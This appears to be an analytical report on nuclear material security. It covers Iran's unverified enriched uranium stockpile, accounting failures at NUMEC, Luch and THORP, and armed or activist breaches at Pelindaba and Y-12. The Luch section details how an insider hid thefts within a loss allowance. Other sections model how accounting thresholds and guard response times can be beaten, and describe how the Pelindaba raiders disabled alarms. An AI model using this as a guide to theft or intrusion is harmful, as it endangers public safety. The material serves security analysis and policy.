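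The agency has also had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and it does not know how many centrifuges the country has. Even if inspectors found all 440.9 kg, they could not rule out that Iran had enriched more uranium somewhere else. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said enrichment stopped because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, the main enrichment sites. The IAEA cannot confirm that enrichment has stopped.

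### Access by permission

The IAEA stopped its inspections in Iran when the bombing started. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June 2025, and by the end of that month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

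In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared site, including the bombed ones. Iran ended it on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on the stockpile. Inspectors could still visit undamaged sites, and by late February 2026 they had been to all of them at least once, except for a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. They had not been to any of the bombed sites.

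On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stopped work for a second time. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters article in the Jerusalem Post, reports no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025, but that depends on what counts as major. The IAEA's June report lists damage to the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor.

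Since then inspectors have visited only Bushehr, in June and September. The reactor there runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so the agency is checking some of the least worrying material in the country.

Iran cannot legally refuse inspectors access. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). But in practice an inspector needs a visa, an escort and someone to open the gate, and the host state controls all three.

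### The plant that nobody has inspected

On 12 June 2025, the day before the war, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency asked for immediate access, Iran agreed, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. The bombing began that day, and the inspectors cancelled the visit.

Inspectors had heard about the plant very late. In 2003, Iran accepted a rule requiring it to send the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran stopped applying the rule in February 2021, which the agency says it had no right to do alone. An older version of the rule required the information only about 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, when a plant may be nearly finished.

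Iran wrote in February 2026 that the Isfahan plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks". The agency cannot check this even from satellite photographs, because it does not know exactly where the plant is. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In March, Grossi said the agency believed a significant amount of the 60% uranium was in the same tunnels. If both beliefs are right, Iran may have an enrichment plant and its best feed material in the same place, though no outsider knows whether the plant has working centrifuges.

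The agency has offered to start with the design documents, which it could examine at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran without anyone entering a bombed tunnel. Iran had not agreed by 13 November, when the agency wrote in its latest quarterly report that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant.

### The argument at the Board

The November report called the lack of information about Iran's uranium a proliferation concern that Iran should put right "with the utmost urgency". It suggested that Iran could begin with technical and gradual measures, and offered to send inspectors back at short notice.

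At the Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out of the bombed facilities. The United States had carried out some of the bombing. Britain, France and Germany had told the Board in March that they took no part in the strikes, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026).

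The Western states can make their case without proof that Iran is making a bomb. Iran had enough material for several, the agency cannot find it, and Iran, which could clear this up, has sent no report on it. The Western states can also cite the Board's finding of 12 June 2025, before the war, that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites.

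Iran answers that normal inspection is impossible while the US president publicly threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities again. It told the agency in February that safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and in November that it would resume them in full once conditions allowed. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

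The dates partly support this argument. The first attack began on the day of a planned inspection. The second came two days after Grossi attended talks between Iran and the United States, and just before technical discussions due in Vienna the following week. Iran's government could reasonably doubt that cooperation would protect it.

Iran's other objection is that it has no solid guarantee that what inspectors learn "would not be used for further attacks". The inspectors' findings reach the Board, which includes the United States. Iran also points to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

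This objection is harder to dismiss than the first. The Board's resolution of November 2025 asked the IAEA to report the locations, quantities and chemical forms of Iran's enriched uranium. Inspectors need the locations to verify the stock, but a bomber or commando unit would also need them to attack it. Iran has not shown that anyone used inspection data to choose targets in 2025 or 2026. But the IAEA cannot promise that this will never happen, because it responds to a missing stockpile by telling other governments.

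Still, the fear of leaks does not explain everything Iran has withheld. Iran could state the total amount that survived without saying where it is. The agency says it has been ready since mid-2025 to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns, and Iran accepted a set of these procedures in Cairo, though it later cancelled that agreement. Grossi argues that Iran's legal duty to cooperate does not depend on the removal of threats. He is probably right about the safeguards agreement, but his legal argument would not make Iran's leaders feel any safer.

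### Who is guarding it?

A thief might want the same uranium. One significant quantity enriched to 60% would be about 42 kg of uranium, or 62 kg of hexafluoride, which a van could carry. A criminal gang would struggle to turn the hexafluoride into metal and build a weapon, but it might look for a buyer who could.

Iran had not joined the CPPNM when the war began in June 2025, so the treaty's duties did not bind it. Security Council Resolution 1540 still required effective protection, but only in general terms. Iran's own forces guard its nuclear sites, and the Revolutionary Guards, a military organisation separate from the regular army, have a command for this purpose. The targets of the February 2026 strikes included Revolutionary Guard command facilities, so the force responsible for preventing theft was under attack.

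War has exposed nuclear material to thieves before. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, looters broke into the stores at Tuwaitha and dumped out natural and low-enriched uranium, many of them because they wanted the drums it was stored in.

Iran seems to have taken the risk of a raid seriously. In June 2026, CNN reported that Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining the entrances to its enriched uranium, according to Crissy's *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (2026). US intelligence sources told CNN that this would make the material harder to remove or destroy under any future deal and could help Iran claim that it could not reach the uranium itself. A day earlier, an American official had said that the two countries were close to a deal in which Iran would give up the uranium (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran fortifies cache of near bomb grade enriched uranium*). By November,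 President Trump was saying that no nuclear deal was needed, and Iranian officials were rejecting proposals to send the uranium abroad (International Business Times, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant*, 2026).

A collapsed and mined tunnel is excellent physical protection because thieves and foreign soldiers would struggle to get in, but it keeps inspectors out just as well. It also protects the uranium only if the uranium was still inside when the tunnel collapsed. In February the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. The vehicles could have been taking cylinders out or bringing in material to block the entrance.

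### What an outsider can tell

The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, thinks Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% probably survived the strikes of June 2025. That judgement does not establish where the uranium is now or who controls it.

| What may have happened | What a satellite could show | What inspectors on site would need |
|---|---|---|
| The uranium is still in the tunnels | Blocked entrances | A way in, then fresh measurements of every cylinder |
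| Bombs scattered some of it | Craters and collapsed rock | Samples from the rubble, with the amount lost still uncertain |
| The government moved it | Vehicles at the entrance | Access to the new store and to Iran's transfer records |
| Someone stole it | Vehicles at the entrance, or nothing unusual | The guards' records and a criminal investigation |

The last two possibilities could look the same even to an inspector in the tunnel. Either way, the cylinders would be gone, and the people explaining their absence would work for the Iranian state. The government could blame thieves if it had taken the uranium for weapons, and it might keep quiet about a real theft because admitting the loss would be humiliating and might bring on another attack.

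Whether the state diverted the uranium or someone stole it hardly matters for the IAEA's legal purposes, since the agency can raise the alarm over material that has gone to purposes unknown. The difference matters a great deal to other governments, which need to put pressure on Tehran if the state diverted the uranium but need Tehran's help quickly if someone stole it.

Before the bombing began, the Board also found, in its resolution of 12 June 2025, that the agency was "not able to verify" that there had been no diversion in Iran. Inspectors still had a figure then for the stock of uranium enriched to 60%, to the nearest tenth of a kilogram. The agency has kept reporting to the Board since, and its reports also go to the Security Council. Older Council resolutions ordering Iran to suspend enrichment came back into force in September 2025, though Iran regards their return as void. The four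 Western powers put another resolution to the Board in September 2026, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

Despite these warnings, IAEA inspectors have not gained access to the cylinders. The agency cannot take custody of the material, so it can only keep telling other governments that it has lost track of it.

On 26 November 2026, Anadolu Agency's *İran'ın İsfahan ve Natanz nükleer sahaları arasında hızla yer altı tesisi* reported a claim by the Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington group that David Albright heads, that Iran was building a fortified underground site unusually fast, halfway between the Isfahan nuclear complex and a mountain near Natanz. Satellite images of the digging cannot show whether any of the 440.9 kg is there.

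## Uranium missing from the books: NUMEC in the 1960s and Luch in 1992

Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium because they could not reach it. Uranium also went missing from a fuel factory in Apollo, Pennsylvania, in the 1960s and from a research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, in 1992, although both had accountants on site every day. An engineer stole the Russian uranium and later explained how. Nobody has established what happened to the American uranium, but suspicion fell on the people who ran the factory. Both sites were in countries with nuclear weapons, so neither was subject to compulsory IAEA safeguards.

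### Material unaccounted for

Accountants check a material balance area with one sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a workshop starts the month with 20.0 kg of uranium, receives 5.0 kg and ships 4.0 kg. It should have 21.0 kg left. If the staff measure everything and find 20.9 kg, then 0.1 kg is unaccounted for. This figure can also be negative, when they find more than the books show.

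The amount unaccounted for should be exactly zero in a store of sealed fuel elements, where staff count whole objects. It rarely is in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because powder sticks in the cracks and corners of equipment, scrap is hard to measure, and every instrument has some error. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, point out that nobody can rule out theft or diversion until someone finds the real cause of the discrepancy, which may mean taking the equipment apart.

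A plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for by 1994, more than eight significant quantities. Much of it was stuck in the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. The operator could measure the plutonium in them only to within about 15%, so even if all 69 kg was there, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of enough for a bomb. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing gloveboxes, and by November 1996 it had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg. At a closed plant in Cadarache, France, the former operator expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium left in the gloveboxes. Two weeks into the clean-up, workers had already collected 22 kg.

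The large reprocessing plant in Cochran's argument separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The IAEA's outside advisers recommended at least a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5% of the time. If 80 kg is the standard deviation of the error, keeping false alarms to 5% means ignoring any discrepancy below about 1.645 × 80 = 132 kg. To have a 95% chance of exceeding that threshold, the true loss would have to be about

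(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 ≈ 263 kg,

or 33 significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues give a similar figure, 246 kg, for a plant of this size. If a state took just 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, barely higher than when nothing was missing.

A lower threshold would catch smaller losses, but false alarms would stop the plant more often, and operators may start to ignore alarms if many are false. The IAEA has instead adopted a weaker detection goal, based on what its instruments can achieve. It also relies on seals and cameras, but these cannot cover every pipe, valve and tank in a reprocessing plant.

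### Luch: theft within the permitted loss

The Luch Scientific Production Association researched reactors that used highly enriched uranium. Leonid Smirnov, an engineer there, weighed the uranium, gave it out to research teams and kept the accounts. In 1992 prices in Russia rose much faster than his pay. He read in a newspaper about people who had stolen 1,200 g of uranium, and decided to do the same. He described his method in a 1996 FRONTLINE interview mistakenly titled *Yuri Smirnov*.

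He waited until his colleagues went out to smoke, then poured some uranium into a small glass vial of the kind the laboratory used for samples. He wiped the vial, checked it with a Geiger counter, wrapped it in paper and carried it home in his bag. The plant had no radiation detectors at its exits, and nobody searched bags. At home he emptied the vial into a jar on his balcony, and the next day he threw the vial out with the laboratory's waste. Hobbs and Moran (2015), in *Insider Threats*, estimate that he did this 25 to 30 times in three and a half months. Investigators put the total at 1,538 g.

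The laboratory's accounts allowed about 3% of the material for "irretrievable loss", such as spills and residue. Smirnov found that by working neatly and gathering up everything, he could keep about 1% a month without exceeding the allowance. According to Hobbs and Moran, the theft therefore did not show on the books, which recorded only an ordinary amount of waste.

The figures are consistent. At 50 to 60 g a vial, 25 to 30 vials would hold 1.25 to 1.8 kg. He took about 440 g a month, so if that was 1%, the laboratory was handling about 44 kg a month and could write off 3% of it, or 1.3 kg. PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* quotes him as saying that he could easily have taken the whole 3%. That seems less likely, because the real losses would have had to be zero.

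Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, an analysis from Sandia National Laboratories, describes the 3% limit as unusually high. A lower limit would have left Smirnov less room to take uranium unnoticed. But he also produced the figures the limit applied to. "I weighed it myself and accounted for it myself," he told FRONTLINE. Under a tighter limit, he could have tried recording a false weight.

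The material Smirnov stole contained 1.2 to 1.4 kg of uranium-235, depending on whether the 1,538 g is the weight of uranium or of uranium oxide. That is about a twentieth of a significant quantity, so the IAEA would not have been looking for so small a loss even if it had been inspecting Luch. At the same rate, Smirnov would have needed five or six years to collect a significant quantity.

He stopped because he had passed his target and was becoming too anxious to continue. He had no buyer but hoped to get about $500, two years' salary, to replace his fridge and stove. On his way to leave the uranium in a station locker, he greeted some neighbours on the platform at Podolsk. The police suspected the neighbours of stealing batteries from a factory, and arrested him along with them. He told the officers what was in his lead-wrapped containers before anyone could open them.

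Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* gives a different version, in which the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. The police were not looking for uranium in either version, and Luch did not know that any was missing. The court gave Smirnov three years' probation. He later said that the plant did not know what to do with the recovered uranium because it could not add the material back to the totals.

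Potter and Sokova (2002) call this the first case of proliferation-significant nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union. "First known case" is safer, because the books would have looked the same if a colleague had done the same thing and avoided the railway station.

### NUMEC: the firm as suspect

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) began making reactor fuel at Apollo in 1959. Its founder and president, Zalman Shapiro, was a chemist who had played a key role in developing the reactor for the first nuclear-powered submarine. The US government owned highly enriched uranium at the plant and leased it to the firm through the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both licensed nuclear companies and promoted nuclear power.

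The AEC relied heavily on NUMEC's financial interest in the uranium, since the firm had to pay for any it lost. *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified records introduced by Mattson, includes the minutes of an AEC staff briefing from February 1966. The staff told the commissioners that the accounting system was based on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might not reveal a deliberate, systematic removal. They also said that a shipper colluding with a foreign government could in theory send more uranium abroad than its records stated.

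This protection was weak because the price was low. The AEC valued 61 kg of highly enriched uranium missing from one NUMEC contract at $736,600, or about $12,000 a kilogram. At that price, a significant quantity cost roughly $300,000. A company would try hard to avoid such a bill, but a government that wanted a bomb could easily have paid it.

The presumption of honesty came from an older American view of domestic controls. *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (Kikuchi, 2017) quotes an early US statement that the managers and staff of nuclear plants would follow national policy, so any attempted theft would probably be small and involve one person or a few. This describes Smirnov well, but it leaves out the possibility that the managers themselves might remove material.

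#### How much was missing

A routine AEC inventory in early 1965 found a shortage at Apollo. In November the commission's own accounting experts supervised another inventory of the whole plant and concluded that 178 kg of uranium-235 had gone missing since the plant opened. Known kinds of processing loss, calculated from NUMEC's records, explained just under half of this amount. The remaining 93.8 kg was nearly four significant quantities.

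Accounts of the case use several different totals, which Mattson's documents help to separate.

| Uranium-235 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 178 kg | Everything missing from the plant's opening to the AEC's 1965 audit |
| 93.8 kg | The part of the 178 kg that no known processing loss explained |
| About 260 kg | Cumulative losses in NUMEC's own records to the end of 1966 |
| 269 kg | Everything missing within three years of the AEC's 1966 finding |
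| 337 kg | The expected final shortfall after a later owner had dismantled the plant |

#### Lost in processing, or sent to Israel?

NUMEC paid for the missing uranium but disputed the AEC's calculation, arguing that processing losses could also account for the unexplained part. Shapiro told the FBI in 1977 that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever diverted enriched uranium from the plant, and that the chance of anyone succeeding was minuscule.

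At Tokai and Cadarache, tens of kilograms of nuclear material built up in equipment without any crime. A 1967 audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO) put NUMEC's cumulative losses at about 1.2% of the uranium-235 it had received, which is close to the measurement error of a modern reprocessing plant.

But the loss on the contract the AEC priced was 6%. Gilinsky and Mattson (2014) report in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* that NUMEC's unexplained losses were a significantly larger share of its throughput than those of other firms. Dismantling the plant did not account for the losses either. It should have turned up any uranium trapped in the equipment, but not uranium that had left with the waste.

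The other explanation is that someone sent the uranium to Israel for its nuclear weapons programme, with help from NUMEC's management. American documents call this a diversion, but the term fits badly because the United States, where the plant stood, was not a suspect. It would not have been an ordinary theft either, since the custodian's managers would have approved it.

Both writers, former officials of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's licensing work, think Israel took the uranium. They point to the owners' close ties to Israel and to NUMEC's regular nuclear shipments there, which the AEC did not check. Israel had a strong motive before it was producing enough plutonium, and security at the plant was lax enough to make theft easy.

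In September 1968 four Israelis with intelligence links visited Apollo. One was Rafi Eitan, who had organised the capture of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina. NUMEC told the AEC that the visitors had discussed plutonium-powered generators. The visit is suspicious, but it came three years after the AEC found the shortage, so it could be directly relevant only to later losses.

A former employee told investigators in 1980 that one night in early 1965 he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like canisters of highly enriched uranium onto a truck, with papers for a ship to Israel. His account, if true, would almost settle whether uranium was diverted to Israel, but he gave it fifteen years later, and two years after the plant's later owner had dismissed him.

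The strongest evidence may be samples the CIA collected near Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex. According to Mattson, they contained uranium enriched to 97.7%. The United States made such uranium only at Portsmouth, Ohio, and only for naval fuel, which NUMEC processed. The highly enriched uranium it had openly supplied to Israel, for a research reactor at another site, was enriched to 93%.

The CIA has not released the analysis. The only document in the collection that mentions the Portsmouth uranium is a 1978 memo by Glenn Seaborg, a former AEC chairman, recording what two government inspectors told him. It does not give the enrichment level, and it notes that official sales to Israel could be the source. Even a confirmed figure of 97.7% would not show how much uranium reached Israel or who sent it.

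#### What the inquiries found

In February 1966 AEC staff advised the commissioners to tell Congress that they had no evidence or suspicion of diversion, but could not say unequivocally that it had not happened. Seaborg told a congressional committee that an FBI inquiry was not warranted. FBI agents interviewed Shapiro that June about whether he should have registered as a foreign agent, but did not ask about the missing uranium.

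Gilinsky and Mattson think the AEC feared that publicity would expose its weak control over privately held bomb material and set back nuclear power. Whatever its motives, the AEC had a conflict of interest, because finding a crime at Apollo would also have exposed its own failure.

The FBI opened a second investigation in 1968 at the CIA's request. It focused on Shapiro's Israeli contacts and ended in 1969, when J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, wrote that the only effective remedy was to end Shapiro's access to secret work. The AEC declined to act. The FBI was first told to investigate the uranium's disappearance in 1976, more than ten years after the inventory. The instruction followed a briefing at which Carl Duckett, a senior CIA official, told the NRC that the CIA believed the uranium had gone to Israel.

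Officials who saw the CIA's evidence disagreed about how strong it was. A National Security Council aide called the case "persuasive, though not conclusive" in July 1977. A few days later Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told President Carter that no evidence proved a diversion and that people were left to judge by instinct. In 1978 the CIA told the NRC that it had no hard evidence but considered diversion a likely possibility.

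The GAO made another attempt in December 1978, in a secret report to Congress that the government declassified in 2010. The GAO concluded that it "cannot say whether or not there was a diversion", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*. The CIA and the FBI had repeatedly refused to give it documents, so it could not check everything it had been told. FBI agents told the auditors that circumstantial information might lead someone to conclude that a diversion had occurred, but that there was no substantive proof.

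The Justice Department never charged Shapiro, who died in 2016. Mattson now calls the evidence for a diversion strong but not incontrovertible, which seems about right for circumstantial evidence. The uranium accounts can't strengthen the case, because they show only that material was missing, and the estimate of how much of the loss had an innocent explanation depended on records kept by the suspect. Investigators could have searched for the uranium and questioned the staff in 1965, while memories were fresh, but nobody did. The CIA could still help by releasing its analysis of the Dimona samples.

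IAEA inspectors would have had a better chance of detecting missing uranium at Apollo than at Luch. The unexplained loss at Apollo was several times the amount they are supposed to detect, and they would not have assumed that the managers were honest. They might still have been unable to tell theft from waste.

### THORP: a warning that came late and met disbelief

At THORP, a British reprocessing plant, operators blamed the accounting system for a real loss of plutonium. A feed pipe to a tank used for measuring incoming material had broken, and about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel ran onto the floor of a cell before anyone noticed. Kuperman and colleagues put its plutonium content at 190 kg, while Bunn puts it at 160 kg.

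The sources also differ on when the warning came. Bunn writes for the Belfer Center that the books had been showing the loss for many months, but people ignored them. In Kuperman and colleagues' version, the accounting itself was slow. The accountants noticed an anomaly only in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and finding the leak took another month.

The operator, British Nuclear Fuels, said afterwards that the accounting system was not designed to track material promptly. Yet a 2001 paper that its staff helped write had described near-real-time accounting at THORP as fully operational. European inspectors also missed the leak, although they were supposed to detect the loss of a single significant quantity within a month.

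Kikuchi cites THORP as evidence that accounting works, because comparing the plutonium shipped with the plutonium received revealed the leak. Several of the plant's safety detectors were malfunctioning, and the accounts did give the first sign of trouble, but by then a thief would have had most of a year to get away.

### Accounting against a patient thief

The IAEA guide on accounting for security distinguishes abrupt theft, in which someone takes material all at once, from protracted theft, in which someone takes a little at a time. Annual inventories are poorly suited to detecting protracted theft, because each removal may be too small to notice and the thief may have finished by the time an inventory reveals the loss.

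Smaller batches help because the permitted loss on each one is smaller. If Luch had balanced its accounts after every 2 kg of uranium, a full 60 g vial would have been 3% of a batch and, with the ordinary waste added, would have exceeded the limit. If Smirnov had kept to 1%, he could have taken only 20 g at a time and would have needed 77 thefts instead of 25 to 30, giving colleagues more chances to walk in on him.

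Accountants can also add up the discrepancies over several months, because random errors partly cancel out while thefts accumulate. If the typical monthly error is 1% of the material handled and a thief takes 1% a month, after nine months the theft is nine times the monthly error, while the random error in the total has grown only threefold. Smirnov would have been harder to catch this way, because he stole for less than four months. Powder that steadily collects in a pipe also adds up, so a rising total is a reason to investigate but does not prove theft.

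Operators have to investigate promptly when the books and the physical stock differ. Bunn highlights the guide's rule that they should not assume waste accounts for the whole difference. In the Belfer Center article, he writes that Soviet plants routinely made that assumption and that more than one American plant has done the same. An operator who counts all missing material as waste will never find a theft in the accounts.

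Separating duties would have made Smirnov's scheme much harder. The IAEA's *Establishing a System for Control of Nuclear Material for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2019) recommends that no one person both handle material and update its records. For example, one employee might weigh a container while another independently enters the result. The accounting manager should also be independent of the departments that process material, so that a production manager cannot tell the accountants to ignore a shortage.

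The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone works with the most sensitive material. Smirnov worked alone and took the uranium when no one else was in the room, so a colleague beside him would have made the theft much harder. Bunn thinks the rule is more useful for deterring thieves than for catching them. In 2015 Russian regulations required two people to enter together, but they did not always have to stay together. Even an attentive colleague can miss a sleight of hand.

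Both people may also be corrupt or under threat. Kikuchi notes that terrorists could take an employee's family hostage, and therefore wants frequent measurements during processing as well as rules about staff. Long-serving employees may not be trustworthy either. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns of a "halo effect", in which managers assume that well-liked employees are trustworthy. It cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

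All of these measures depend on managers who want to know whether material is missing. Under the IAEA guide, an accounting manager who finds a shortage can go directly to the general manager. At Apollo, that would have meant reporting to the people under suspicion. A regulator therefore has to check the custodian by making its own measurements. In Japan, according to Kikuchi, national inspectors have access to almost all nuclear material and compare it with what operators have declared. If the AEC had measured what was inside NUMEC's crates before they left for Israel, it could have tested the suspicion at the time.

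## Break-ins at Pelindaba in 2007 and Y-12 in 2012

Smirnov could carry uranium out of Luch in his bag because he worked there. Outsiders have to get past fences, alarms and guards, and physical protection has to stop them while they are still on the site. In November 2007, armed intruders at Pelindaba in South Africa reached the emergency control room and shot an employee. In July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists reached the wall of the main US store of highly enriched uranium, at Y-12 in Tennessee. Neither site lost any uranium.

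### Detection, delay and response

The design of a physical protection system starts with a description of the attackers it must defeat, called the design basis threat. The state decides how many attackers there might be, what weapons, explosives and skills they might have, and whether an insider might help them. The operator designs the system to defeat this threat, and the state accepts the risk of any greater one. The IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, a guide for states, notes that the probability of an attack is very hard to estimate. Planners can instead assume that an attack will happen and ask whether it would succeed.

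The system then has to detect the intruders, delay them and respond in time.

A site has detected an intruder only when a sensor has tripped, the alarm has reached a control room, and someone there has worked out what caused it, a step the guide calls assessment. The probabilities of these steps multiply, so the chance of detection can't be higher than that of the weakest step. If a sensor catches 95% of intruders, 99% of its alarms reach the control room, and staff correctly judge half of those, the chance of detection is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 47%.

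Distance, fences, doors and locks delay intruders, which gives guards time to arrive. Delay before the first alarm is "of no value" to the response, because the guards do not yet know they need to come, although a forbidding fence may still deter some people.

The guards arrive in time if

time the intruders still need after the first alarm > time to assess the alarm + time for guards to arrive.

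Suppose thieves need 1 minute to cut the outer fence, 2 to cross the yard, 3 to break down the building's door, 8 to open the vault, and 4 to load the uranium and leave. That makes 18 minutes. A sensor trips as they get through the fence, with 17 minutes of work left. The control room checks a camera in 1 minute, and armed guards take another 8 to arrive. If the camera is broken, an officer has to go and look, which takes 6 minutes instead of 1.

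| What goes wrong | Time the thieves still need | Time to assess and arrive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 min | 1 + 8 = 9 min | Guards arrive 8 min early |
| The camera is broken | 17 min | 6 + 8 = 14 min | Guards arrive 3 min early |
| Staff ignore the fence alarm and act on the one at the door | 12 min | 1 + 8 = 9 min | Guards arrive 3 min early |
| Both | 12 min | 6 + 8 = 14 min | Thieves leave 2 min before the guards arrive |

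The site can withstand either fault alone but not both. Another fence outside the sensor would not help, even if it took ten minutes to cut, because the thieves would still have 17 minutes of work left when the alarm went off.

Saboteurs need less time than thieves because they do not have to get away. In the example, they would reach the uranium 13 minutes after the fence alarm, so the broken camera alone would make the guards arrive a minute too late.

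The IAEA therefore suggests putting sensors next to barriers, so that intruders meet an obstacle as soon as they set off an alarm. For the most dangerous material, it also recommends testing the guards with a mock attack at least once a year. The timing rule works better against outsiders than insiders, because an employee can spread a theft over months, as Smirnov did, without ever having to finish before guards arrive.

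### Pelindaba

South Africa's apartheid government secretly built six nuclear bombs. The country later dismantled them, melted down their cores and stored the uranium in a basement vault at Pelindaba, a research centre west of Pretoria. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, puts the stock at about 220 kg (485 pounds). If it is about 90% enriched, that is nearly eight significant quantities.

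Shortly after midnight on 8 November 2007, four armed men cut through the outer fence at Pelindaba. They had chosen a spot at the bottom of a ravine, which guards on the perimeter road could not see. According to CBS News' *Nuke Facility Raid An Inside Job?*, one of them spent about 20 minutes working his way under 10,000-volt wires. He then went straight to an electrical box, bypassed its anti-tampering device, disabled the alarms, cut the communications cable and turned off part of the fence. This also disabled the alarms on a nearby gate, through which the men could have driven a vehicle out.

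A camera filmed the men, but no guard reported them. They walked three-quarters of a mile uphill to the fire station, found the hidden latch that held a ladder on a fire engine, and climbed into the emergency control centre next door.

The supervisor scheduled that night used a wheelchair, but he had swapped shifts to go to a party. His replacement, Ria Meiring, had brought her dog and her fiancé, Anton Gerber, an off-duty employee of the centre. The dog's barking alerted them, and they called security before the men burst in. One intruder held a gun to Meiring's head while others fought Gerber and shot him in the chest. Gerber survived, and the men fled the way they had come. According to Bunn (2010), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, they had been inside the fence for 45 minutes.

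At about the same time, a second armed group tried to enter from the other side of the site. Sowetan's *NO THREAT TO reactor* (2008) reports that a security patrol exchanged fire with this group and drove it off, but Bunn writes that the guards reportedly fled.

The security office was three minutes from the control centre. CBS News saw a phone log showing that guards took 24 minutes to arrive after Gerber's call. Rob Adam, who ran the Nuclear Energy Corporation of South Africa (Necsa), the state company that operates Pelindaba, said they took less time but could not give a figure.

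The guards could therefore start responding only after the phone call, and the 20 minutes under the wires gave them no extra time. More fences, cameras and locks stood between the men and the uranium. If the phone log is right, those layers would have had to hold the men back for 24 minutes. A former US intelligence official told the Center for Public Integrity that the men could have got the uranium if they had been more determined. Waldo Stumpf, a former head of South African nuclear programmes, said there was "no way" into the vault. Both claims are hard to check without knowing how long the vault's door and walls would hold.

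According to Bunn, South Africa's security regulations did not yet include a design basis threat, which would have specified the kind of attack Pelindaba had to prepare for. *A Nuclear Site Is Breached* (Zenko, 2007) points out that Necsa had supposedly improved security after another break-in two years earlier.

#### Burglary, or an attempt on the uranium?

Necsa at first called the attack an armed robbery, according to World Nuclear News' *Armed robbery at Pelindaba* (2007). Adam later described it to CBS as "random criminality" by "one technically sophisticated individual with some friends". He said sophisticated terrorists would have killed Gerber. Abdul Minty, a senior South African diplomat on nuclear policy, also thought it was probably a burglary. The men had picked up a computer but left it behind.

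But Adam also commissioned a private investigator. South Africa has never published the investigator's 98-page report of March 2009, but people who know its contents told the Center for Public Integrity, in *The assault on Pelindaba*, that he or she thought the raid was carefully planned, had inside help and probably targeted the uranium. Bunn agrees, and finds the burglary theory absurd because nobody would break through a 10,000-volt fence to steal a mobile phone.

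Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables* reported a third theory, from leaked intelligence documents, that China was behind the break-in. Pelindaba was developing fuel for a new type of reactor, so industrial spies would have had something to look for.

The evidence of inside knowledge is strong. The men knew about the electrical box, the gap in camera coverage and the latch on the ladder, and Necsa itself said that they had prior knowledge of the security measures. Their target is much less clear. Taking over the control centre would have been a sensible first step towards the vault, because staff there monitored alarms and could call for help, but the men could also have come for the computers in the building. They left after one fight and a phone call, before showing where they meant to go next. William Tobey, a senior American nuclear security official at the time, was convinced that an insider took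 part but remained unsure what the raiders wanted.

Police could have narrowed this down, but they did not interview Gerber for ten months and never questioned the two men the private investigator suspected. Zenko reports that police arrested three suspects in the second group's attempt within days, but more than seven years later nobody had been charged.

#### The uranium was under safeguards

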